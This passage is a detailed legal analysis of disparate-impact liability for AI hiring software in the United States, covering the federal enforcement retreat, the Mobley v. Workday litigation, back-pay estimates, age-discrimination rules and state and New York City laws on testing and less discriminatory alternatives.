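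The duty to search that Black and colleagues propose is one answer. Hilligoss reports another from the Cornell professor Ifeoma Ajunwa, who argues that an employer's failure to audit its hiring software should be enough to establish an initial case of intentional discrimination, because the employer has a duty not to discriminate and knows more about the problem. That would encourage audits, but carelessness is weak evidence of intent. Burris instead wants Congress to let plaintiffs win at the third step by showing that the employer used machine learning negligently and so contributed to the disparate impact. Negligence better describes what Employer Y did wrong. Some states take a gentler approach by giving employers credit for testing.

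Courts could reduce the problem without new legislation by holding that an employer refuses any good alternative it could easily have found. They would have to apply this rule to pass rates the employer could have measured as well as those it did. Otherwise employers would tell their developers to stop logging pass rates.

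## What employers face under federal law in late 2026

A rejected applicant who relies on clause (ii) in late 2026 must do so without the federal government's help. The EEOC and the Justice Department still have the power to bring disparate-impact cases, but their policy is not to use it. Applicants can sue on their own, as before, and one group is suing the software company Workday in a case that could cover millions of people.

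### The government's withdrawal

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. The order told agencies to give low priority to enforcing such liability, and gave the attorney general and the EEOC's chair 45 days to review pending investigations and lawsuits that relied on a disparate-impact theory. Its reasoning is close to Justice Scalia's in *Ricci*, that employers who fear being sued over a racial gap will balance their workforces by race. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, a note from a law firm that represents employers, predicted that the order would almost certainly reduce government enforcement.

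The EEOC followed in September 2025 with an internal memorandum telling its field offices to close, by the end of the month, any charge based only on disparate impact. (A charge is the complaint that a worker or applicant must file with the agency before suing.) This matters more for algorithms than for most hiring practices because an applicant rejected by software may have no evidence except a rejection email. An EEOC investigator can demand the employer's records before any lawsuit begins, with a subpoena if necessary, at no cost to the applicant.

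Leah Cross, who had delivered packages for Amazon in Colorado, challenged the EEOC's policy in *Cross v. EEOC*, filed in October 2025 after the agency closed her charge. She had alleged that Amazon's delivery schedules left drivers no time to find a bathroom and that this was harder on women. Title VII says that the EEOC "shall" investigate a charge, so the text gives Cross a respectable argument. But appeals courts have usually refused to let people sue the EEOC over how it handled a charge, because they can sue the employer instead. Cross can answer that she is challenging a policy that covers every such charge, not a mistake in handling hers. Even if she wins, she will get only an investigation, not a judgment against Amazon.

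The EEOC is also moving to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. It sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review in October 2026, Law360 reported. Final action was scheduled for November, with an effective date in January 2027. On that schedule, the Guidelines still apply in December 2026.

Rescission would not change what a plaintiff has to prove, since clause (ii) is in the statute. It would remove the federal government's only written instruction to employers to look for less discriminatory procedures and record what they find. An expert could still calculate an impact ratio, but the agencies would no longer endorse the four-fifths threshold. A plaintiff challenging a model that an employer chose in 2024 could still argue that the employer ignored the federal advice in force at the time.

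A later administration can still change course, because a new president can revoke an executive order in a day. An employer may use the same hiring model for years, so the model may still be in use if the policy changes.

### How an applicant gets to court

An applicant has 180 days from the rejection to file a charge with the EEOC, or 300 days in the many states where a state or local agency also handles such complaints. If the EEOC dismisses the charge, it must send the applicant a notice of the right to sue. If it is still considering the charge after 180 days, the applicant can ask for the notice. The applicant has 90 days after receiving the notice to sue.

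According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (Winston and Cooks, 2024), Derek Mobley, the lead plaintiff in the Workday case, filed a charge in June 2021 and received his right-to-sue notice in November 2022. An applicant who alleges only disparate impact today should get the notice much sooner, because the EEOC no longer investigates such charges. The applicant can then sue sooner, but the 90 days to do so start before the applicant has learned anything from an investigation. If the applicant leaves disparate impact out of the charge to keep it open, a court may refuse to hear that claim.

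Rejected applicants seldom know when an employer chose its model, and the choice may be years old, but *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010) makes this less of an obstacle to bringing a claim. Black applicants missed the deadline for challenging Chicago's decision to use a high cutoff on a 1995 firefighters' exam. The city kept hiring from the top group for years, and the Supreme Court unanimously held that the applicants could still challenge each later round of hiring that used the cutoff. An employer that rejected a less discriminatory model in 2024 can therefore face a charge from someone its existing model turns down in December 2026.

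### What a plaintiff can win

In 42 U.S.C. § 1981a, Congress limited compensatory damages (for harm such as emotional distress) and punitive damages to intentional discrimination, expressly excluding practices that are unlawful because of their disparate impact. A plaintiff who wins at the third step can get back pay, attorney's fees and a court order, which might require the employer to stop using its model, adopt the alternative or offer jobs to people it rejected.

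Back pay is what the applicant would have earned in the job minus what the applicant earned, or could reasonably have earned, elsewhere. It can reach back up to two years before the charge. The Supreme Court held in *Albemarle* that an employer's good intentions are not a reason to refuse back pay, so an employer that honestly thought its model was the best available could still owe several years of it.

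The amount depends mostly on how many people the case covers. The employer with 200 jobs uses Model 1, although Model 2 would have selected 18 more people from group B. Suppose each job pays $60,000 a year, rejected applicants earn $45,000 elsewhere, and the court awards two years of back pay.

Back pay = 18 jobs × $15,000 a year × 2 years = $540,000

Model 1 rejected 350 people from group B, and nobody can say which 18 of them would have been hired. In such cases, courts often divide the total among everyone affected, which here comes to about $1,540 each.

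| Hypothetical case | Rejected applicants from group B | Jobs lost | Back pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One applicant's share | 1 | 0.05 | $1,540 |
| Everybody this employer rejected | 350 | 18 | $540,000 |
| The same model at 500 such employers | 175,000 | 9,000 | $270 million |

Few people would sue over $1,540, and a lawyer would have to spend far more than that on an expert to compare the two models. A vendor has to worry about the amount in the third row. A single employer would owe a modest amount by comparison, although it would also have to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees, which could exceed the back pay.

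The amount of back pay also depends on how the plaintiffs establish liability. If the employer could not justify Model 1 at all, they would argue for the number of jobs group B would have received at equal selection rates. That number is 80 instead of 50, and back pay for the 30 additional jobs would be $900,000. Plaintiffs who win only because Model 2 was available have a good claim to back pay for 18 jobs and a weaker claim for all 30.

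As a result of *Lewis*, Chicago hired 111 of the Black applicants it had passed over and paid about $30 million, shared among some 6,000 people.

Many employers can avoid class actions by requiring applicants to agree to arbitrate disputes individually, which the Supreme Court has generally allowed. Because an applicant may have little reason to pursue a claim alone for a likely award of $1,540, such an agreement may protect an employer better than any argument about the third step of the disparate-impact test.

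### Why age cases are different

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over. It allows disparate-impact claims, but a plaintiff can't win one by proving that a less discriminatory model was available.

The Supreme Court explained why in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005). Jackson, Mississippi, had given proportionally larger raises to police officers with less than five years' service, to bring their pay into line with nearby forces, and older officers sued. The ADEA permits an employer to act on a "reasonable factor other than age", and Congress did not extend the 1991 rules on disparate impact to the ADEA. The Court ruled against the officers, saying that the city might have had other reasonable ways to reach its goal, but the one it chose "was not unreasonable".

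*Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008) made the defense somewhat harder to establish. A laboratory scored its employees on performance, flexibility and critical skills, and laid off 31 of them, 30 of whom were at least 40. The Court held that the employer must prove its factor was reasonable, but confirmed that the business necessity test does not apply in age cases.

| | Title VII | ADEA |
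|---|---|---|
| What the employer must prove | The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age |
| Can a better alternative win the case? | Yes | No |
| Can rejected applicants claim disparate impact? | Yes | Courts disagree |
| How a group sues | Class action, usually covering everybody who does not opt out | Collective action, covering only those who opt in |

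Courts disagree about whether rejected applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA, because its wording differs from Title VII's. Title VII's disparate-impact provision mentions "applicants for employment", while the matching passage of the ADEA refers only to employees. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that rejected applicants therefore can't bring these claims.

An alternative can still be useful evidence in an age case. In a 2012 regulation, the EEOC said that an employer's reasonableness depends partly on the steps it took to reduce harm to older workers and how burdensome such steps would have been. An employer would look less reasonable if it rejected a model that was just as accurate, cost no more and had a smaller age gap. But this would be only one consideration among several, and an employer can fairly easily defend using a model that predicts sales.

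In August 2023, iTutorGroup, which hired online English tutors, agreed to pay $365,000 to more than 200 applicants in the EEOC's best-known settlement over hiring software. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. Rejecting people because of their age is disparate treatment, so nobody had to compare selection rates or propose a less discriminatory algorithm. The EEOC was enforcing this much older and simpler rule, although commentators sometimes cite the case as proof that it was enforcing its 2023 position on AI.

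### *Mobley v. Workday*: the vendor as an agent

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability. He did not sue the employers. His lawyers, Winston and Cooks, say that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onward and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

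Workday replied that these laws regulate employers and employment agencies, and that it was neither. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin (2024) agreed that Workday was not an employment agency. But Title VII, the ADEA and the Americans with Disabilities Act all define "employer" to include an employer's "agent". Lin held that a company can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, because employers could otherwise escape the law by hiring a contractor.

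In 2024, the EEOC argued in the case that these laws apply to vendors of AI tools, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The agency's later retreat does not undermine Lin's conclusion, because that conclusion depends on the statutory definition.

Lin distinguished software that takes part in the decision from software that only carries out instructions. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refused to interview the oldest, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's tools take part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin was ruling on his allegations, before either side had proved anything. A vendor whose product applies only the employer's own criteria can still argue that it is not an agent.

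Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate. As a result, compensatory and punitive damages are not available on the federal race claim.

Employers left out of the suit against Workday can still be liable, because an agent's liability does not end the employer's own. Workday's main defense would also place responsibility on its customers. In a November 2026 filing, it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). If a court accepts that defense, applicants will have to sue the companies that made the decisions.

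### How many applicants can sue Workday together

The largest group so far is people with age claims. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Lin let Mobley notify applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and been "denied employment recommendations". An applicant was denied a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result or Workday rejected the applicant automatically. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares a résumé with the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin did not decide whether "good" counts as a recommendation.

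Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, and that hundreds of millions of people might join. Lin answered that an allegation of widespread discrimination is no reason not to notify the people affected. She thought the applicants had enough in common because the main issue, whether the system has a disparate impact on people over 40, would have the same answer for all of them.

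This reasoning makes hiring software easier to challenge in group lawsuits than human judgment. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women because thousands of managers had made the pay and promotion decisions separately. The Court added that a biased test given to every applicant would be different, and Lin quoted that passage. The comparison depends on Workday having a single system. Seyfarth points out that most of Lin's opinion refers to an "AI recommendation system" without defining it.

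Lin also applied a lenient standard, close to asking whether the allegations were plausible. She put off a closer look until the two sides had exchanged evidence.

In November 2025, Mobley asked to add three more plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In March 2026, Lin confirmed that rejected applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. Workday had argued that Congress would not have tried, and failed, to amend the act to cover applicants if the act already covered them. Lin replied that the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The Ninth Circuit may eventually side with the Seventh and Eleventh, which would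 end the largest part of the case.

The plaintiffs have also asked for nationwide class actions covering race, sex, age and disability. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) covered the request for Black applicants in September. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed the classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings gives three main arguments:

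- Two different companies built the challenged features, using different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- For the great majority of the 15,000, nothing shows that Workday's AI ever scored them.
- The plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

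Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data they obtained do not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. If that is right, the age claim has a serious gap at the first step. The comparison of employers is less damaging than it sounds, because most applications fail anywhere, and a list of failures can't show whether the software raised the failure rate for one group. Showing that would require selection rates for all applicants.

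Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. As of December 2026, no court has found that Workday's tools have a disparate impact.

### Whether a less discriminatory alternative is at issue

The question of a less discriminatory alternative is barely part of the case against Workday so far. In the 2024 complaint, Winston and Cooks accused Workday of "refusing to adopt or follow" selection procedures that do not discriminate, but they named no such procedure. They also wrote that Workday "could easily prevent" the bias, without saying how. The "refusing to adopt or follow" accusation appears in a passage about why the case suits a class action, not in the counts alleging disparate impact. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint, but the main rulings have been about who can sue, whom they can sue and which evidence they can see.

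A plaintiff does not need to identify a less discriminatory alternative in a complaint, because the issue arises only if the employer justifies its practice. In this case, it could arise for the race and sex claims under Title VII. It could not decide the age claim, the only one for which Lin has approved a group so far.

If the case reaches the third step, the plaintiffs will have trouble showing what Workday knew about other versions of its tools. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. The plaintiffs had argued, in line with *Upjohn*, that the underlying facts are not privileged. Beeler's ruling suggests that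 a company whose lawyers run its bias tests from the start has a better chance of keeping the results private than *Upjohn* alone would indicate.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, the plaintiffs had also asked for the data on group membership that Workday used to check its models for bias. Workday said "no such data exists", and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this and denied the request. The plaintiffs would therefore have to measure the gaps between groups themselves, which would not prove that Workday knew of them.

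The plaintiffs could propose switching the feature off, an obvious alternative that needs no new algorithm. Nearly 500 of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations hired without it, and *Jones* suggests that an option already in use can count as available. But an employer with 5,000 applications for one job would answer that recruiters can't read them all, and after *Clady* a court would probably treat saving recruiters' time as a legitimate need. The plaintiffs would also have to show that recruiters working without the feature choose a less skewed group. A different setting or a rival product might meet the need for speed, but the plaintiffs would have to name and test it.

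## State and city rules on testing hiring algorithms and adopting alternatives

An applicant with a weak-looking federal claim may have a stronger one under state law. California and New Jersey already hold employers liable for not adopting a less discriminatory alternative, and Illinois will do so expressly from January 1, 2027. Colorado's new AI law and New York City's Local Law 144 mostly require employers to make disclosures. Texas's 2026 AI law gives applicants less protection than federal law does. It covers only intentional discrimination, which a disparate impact can't prove by itself, according to National Law Review.

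### California: what the employer did with its test results

California's regulations on automated-decision systems took effect on October 1, 2025. They implement the Fair Employment and Housing Act, the state's main law against job discrimination. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) covers any computational process that makes or helps a person make an employment decision, such as a résumé screener or a scored game. A company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf is the employer's agent, and the Act treats agents as employers. Judge Lin reached a similar conclusion about Workday by interpreting federal law.

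CalChamber's *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1* points out that California employers don't have to test their software for bias. But if an applicant sues, evidence of testing or the lack of it is relevant. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the tests were, what they found, and "the response to the results". Bloomberg Law's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry 'Backdoor' Mandate for Audits* reported doubts about whether employers could find enough credible outside auditors.

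Under federal law, Employer Y in the earlier example may benefit at the third step because it never tested its model. In California, a plaintiff can use the lack of testing against Employer Y, and can likewise use Employer X's failure to adopt the better model it found against Employer X.

The Council did not explain how much weight this evidence deserves or which issue it helps to decide. An employer that tested carefully must still prove that a model with an adverse impact is job related. Test results will probably matter most on the question of alternatives, because a plaintiff can use them to show that a better model existed, or an employer to show that it looked and found none.

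Under the Council's separate regulation on defenses, *Section 11010 Affirmative Defenses to Employment Discrimination*, a practice that the business needs may still be unlawful if another practice would accomplish the purpose "equally well" with less discriminatory effect. California's standard jury instruction, in the 2003 version from Justia's *California Civil Jury Instructions (CACI)*, requires the plaintiff to prove that the alternative would work equally well and discriminate less, but not that the employer refused to adopt it. The drafters noted that Title VII requires a refusal and that no published opinion had decided whether California does. An applicant could therefore argue that it doesn't matter whether the employer knew about the better model.

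The applicant might even argue that the employer has to disprove alternatives. Justia's *CACI No. 2503. Affirmative Defense* quotes a test from a 1987 state appeals court case, with wording from *Lorillard*, under which a business necessity exists only if no acceptable alternative is available. But the same state court described California's standards as identical to Title VII's, which helps an employer argue that the plaintiff must prove both the alternative and the employer's refusal to adopt it. The phrase "equally well" also favors employers, because a judge who read it literally would reject even Model 2 from the earlier example, which was almost as valid as Model 1.

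California requires employers to keep more records than federal law does. They must preserve selection criteria and automated-decision data for four years, including data used to develop or customize a system for a particular employer. That probably covers a log of 200 models that an employer's team built to fill its own sales job, but perhaps not a vendor's records of a product it sells to everybody. Employers must also keep data on applicants' race, sex and national origin, separately from the files that decision-makers see. Applicants can decline to give this information, but few employers will be able to claim that they had no way to compare pass rates across groups.

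### New Jersey: an alternative that need not be equally effective

New Jersey's rules are more favorable to plaintiffs on how good an alternative must be. Under the state Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), once an employer has justified its practice, the applicant has to show a less discriminatory way of achieving the employer's interest. The rules took effect on December 15, 2025, and the Division describes them as restating existing law.

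The Division first proposed that the alternative be "equally effective". The state's ACLU and bar association objected, and the Division deleted the phrase. It explained that an alternative may take somewhat more labor, time or money than the employer's practice, or be somewhat less efficient, as long as it actually serves the employer's interest. Model 3, which had a much smaller gap than Model 1 but lower validity, would be more likely to qualify as an alternative in New Jersey than under most of the federal formulas. The Division did not say how large a loss would be too much.

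Business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, complained that employers would have to adopt less effective practices and would pay more attention to race to avoid being sued. The Division replied that employers can still argue that an alternative does not serve their interests. It also wrote that recent Supreme Court decisions do not use the phrase "equally effective". That is true, but the Court asked for an "equally valid" alternative in *Ricci*. The Division quoted *Ricci* only for its looser description of the third step. The omission may not matter much, because New Jersey's courts can depart from federal precedent when they interpret state law.

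The rules also omit the federal requirement that the employer refuse the alternative. An employer could still argue that the requirement applies, because the Division wrote in the same document that its employment standard is the same as Title VII's, which it described as including a refusal. The text of the rule is a better guide than this general comparison to Title VII, but no New Jersey court is bound to accept either reading yet.

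In New Jersey, an applicant needs evidence that is "not hypothetical or speculative", such as selection rates by sex. The plaintiffs in *Gillespie* would have lost there too, because they had no data on the exams they proposed.

The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights also allows a challenge before an employer uses a practice, if the practice will "predictably" have a disparate impact and the employer has approved, announced or otherwise finalized it. The Division first published these provisions in its *Disparate Impact Discrimination Rule Notice of Proposal* (2024) and later adopted them. Nobody can challenge an option that the employer is still debating internally, so a team comparing 200 models is safe from such a challenge until it picks one. After that, a log showing that the chosen model passes women at 62% of the men's rate could support a case before anybody has applied, and the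 state attorney general could bring it.

Employers that buy their software must take reasonable steps to ensure the vendor's product complies. The Division proposed an example in which an employer that took such steps would avoid liability for a vendor's discriminatory algorithm, but deleted it from the final rules, so employers can't count on that protection. Under the rules, a tool may have a disparate impact if the employer uses it without adequate testing.

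In housing, the Division put the burden of proof on the landlord, who must prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. A landlord can do so by identifying the options it considered and explaining its choice. The Division reasoned that housing providers are better placed than tenants to assess the alternatives. An employer with a development log is likewise better placed than job applicants, but the Division left the burden on the applicants.

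The Division relied on *NAACP v. North Hudson Regional Fire and Rescue* (2011), a federal case from New Jersey, to show that an alternative can differ from the original practice. The fire department hired only residents of certain towns, and defended this partly as a way to get Spanish-speaking firefighters. The Third Circuit agreed with the trial judge that the department could recruit bilingual candidates instead. This would probably take more time, as the Division noted, but it would serve the purpose better and exclude fewer Black applicants.

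### Illinois: a ban now and a fuller test in 2027

Illinois has passed two relevant laws. The first, an amendment to the state's Human Rights Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It bans employers from using AI in recruitment, hiring and other decisions if the effect is to discriminate against employees, according to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment Update* (2024). It also bans using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must tell people that they are using AI, but the amendment does not prescribe steps to prevent discriminatory results, according to Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment*.

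None of these duties mentions alternatives. If a court read the ban literally, an employer would be liable for any discriminatory effect, and a plaintiff would not need to prove that a less discriminatory alternative existed. A court is more likely to read the ban as subject to the usual defenses. Employers may also argue that the word "employees" excludes applicants, as the Seventh Circuit held under the federal age discrimination law. That argument is weaker here, because a ban that covers recruitment and hiring would make little sense if it did not protect applicants.

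Illinois published draft rules on the AI notices in May 2026 and withdrew them within weeks. The statute still applies, so employers must give notice without knowing exactly what form it should take (Seyfarth, *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules*, 2026).

The second law, the Civil Rights Safeguard Act, deals with alternatives and covers employment, credit and public accommodations. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 31, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Orrick's *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions* (2026), a lender's practice that has a discriminatory effect is unlawful if it is not necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, or if another practice could serve that interest.

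It is less clear who has the burden of proof on alternatives in an employment case. According to Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Bill to Ban Disparate Impact Job Bias Goes to Pritzker* (2026), employers can defeat a claim by showing that their criteria serve a legitimate purpose that less discriminatory means could not. On that reading, the burden is on the employer, and an employer that never looked for alternatives would struggle to prove that none existed. Illinois would then have something close to the duty to search that Black and colleagues want. But Bloomberg Law also called the language similar to Title VII's, which puts the burden on the plaintiff, so employers will probably dispute that the burden is theirs.

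### Colorado: a duty that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required employers to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run risk-management programs, and complete regular impact assessments. A regulator could have argued that an employer failed to use reasonable care if it ignored a good alternative in its files. That argument will go untested because the legislature moved the law's starting date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and then replaced the law before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14.

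DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Colorado's new law eliminates the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. From January 1, 2027, employers whose software materially influences a hiring decision must give notice, explain the decision in plain language, let people correct their data and offer meaningful human review. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* adds that they must keep records for three years. Human review may reverse one applicant's rejection, but the employer can keep using the same model for everyone else.

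Neither version of the AI law is in force in December 2026. Applicants can still bring ordinary disparate-impact claims under Colorado law. Epstein Becker Green lists Colorado among eight states that have kept or expanded such claims.

### New York City: published ratios, and an older law on alternatives

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion for jobs in the city. An employer that uses such software must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results, including impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and tell candidates that it uses the software.

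The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool. The auditor does not have to look for alternatives or measure validity.

A published ratio can also look better than actual hiring results. If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group scoring above the median, regardless of the employer's cutoff. Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores, with averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart.

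| | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median, as published | 55.0% | 45.0% | 0.82 |
| In the top 10%, whom the employer interviews | 12.2% | 7.8% | 0.64 |

The employer would publish a ratio above four-fifths while its interviews fell well short of it.

Enforcement has been light. State auditors reported in December 2025 that the city had received only two complaints in two years, according to National Law Review. They checked 32 employers' websites and found at least 17 possible violations that the city had missed.

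An applicant who wants to argue about alternatives should instead use the New York City Human Rights Law, the city's general discrimination law. Under section 8-107(17) of the Administrative Code, the plaintiff only has to produce substantial evidence that an alternative with less disparate impact is available, and does not have to prove that the employer refused to adopt it. The employer must then prove that the alternative would not serve it as well.

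An applicant could use the two laws together, citing one vendor's published ratio to help show a gap and a rival vendor's higher ratio to suggest an alternative. The comparison would be rough because the vendors may have tested different groups of applicants, but the employer would have to respond to it.

### What the differences are worth to an applicant

The table lists the rules that will apply from January 1, 2027.

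| Law | Who is covered | What the employer must test or keep | Who must prove the alternative | Who enforces it | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Employers of five or more, and their agents | Records for four years; no required test | Probably the applicant | Civil Rights Department; private suits | Back pay, emotional-distress damages, sometimes punitive damages |
| New Jersey | Employers of any size | Reasonable steps to check a vendor's tool | The applicant | Division on Civil Rights, attorney general; private suits | Back pay, emotional-distress damages, sometimes punitive damages |
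| Illinois | Employers with at least one employee in the state | Notice that it uses AI | Unclear; perhaps the employer | Department of Human Rights; private suits | Back pay and actual damages; penalties up to $70,000 for repeat offenders |
| Colorado AI law | Developers and users of tools that materially influence hiring | Records for three years | Not addressed | Attorney general | Correction of data and human review |
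| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies using covered tools | Yearly audit; published impact ratios | Not addressed | Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation |
| New York City Human Rights Law | Employers of four or more | No specific test | The employer, after the applicant produces substantial evidence | Commission on Human Rights; private suits | Back pay, compensatory damages, sometimes punitive damages |

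New Jersey's rules come closest to the EEOC's 2023 sentence. An employer there can be liable for not adopting a less discriminatory algorithm, even if that algorithm is not equally effective. The rules go further than the EEOC's position in that the employer need not have considered the alternative. California's phrase "the response to the results" better matches the situation the EEOC described, in which an employer has the figures and does not act on them. However, it only identifies evidence for courts to consider.

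Applicants may also recover more money by suing under state law. Title VII excludes damages for emotional distress in disparate-impact cases, but the California and New Jersey statutes do not. If each of the 350 rejected applicants in the earlier back-pay example received $5,000 for distress, the employer would owe $1.75 million on top of the $540,000 in back pay. But applicants would usually have to prove their distress individually, which makes a large group award harder to get. Punitive damages require serious misconduct, such as malice, so an employer that simply chose the more accurate model is unlikely to owe them.

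Some states also let an applicant win an age discrimination case by proving that a less discriminatory alternative existed, but federal law does not. California and New Jersey apply the same test to age as to race and sex. California's jury instruction uses people over 40 as its example of a protected group.

Rescission of the Uniform Guidelines should matter less in these two states because both adopted the 1978 text as part of their own rules. The instruction to investigate alternatives during a validity study will probably remain in effect there unless a state changes its rules or a court objects.

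### Federal challenges to the state rules

In his April 2025 order on disparate-impact liability, President Trump also told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose it. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He criticized Colorado's 2024 act in that order, saying its ban on algorithmic discrimination could force AI models to produce false results. Neither order can cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

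The AI company xAI has also sued over Colorado's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (May 2026) warned that the suit could delay the replacement law. Because Colorado has dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, the outcome matters less for the adoption of less discriminatory alternatives than it would have a year ago.

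A constitutional challenge could do more damage to the rules in California and New Jersey than the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion, which interprets Title VII and does not bind the states. Watson (2026) argues in *The Coming Collision*, a Washington Legal Foundation paper, that California's disparate-impact rules are vulnerable under the Equal Protection Clause. Justice Scalia objected that disparate-impact law pushes employers to make decisions based on race. If the Supreme Court accepted his objection, the objection would apply to state laws too.

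Title VII leaves state discrimination laws in place unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. An opponent would therefore have to show that adopting the less discriminatory model is disparate treatment. For Model 2, the *Ricci* majority's approval of fair test design weighs against that argument. Model 3 is harder for the employer because New Jersey law might require adopting it despite its lower validity, and an applicant whom Model 1 would have passed could then sue under Title VII. Liability under New Jersey law would not be a defense. Under *Ricci*, the employer would need a strong basis to expect liability under Title VII, and Model 3 may not be good enough to provide one.
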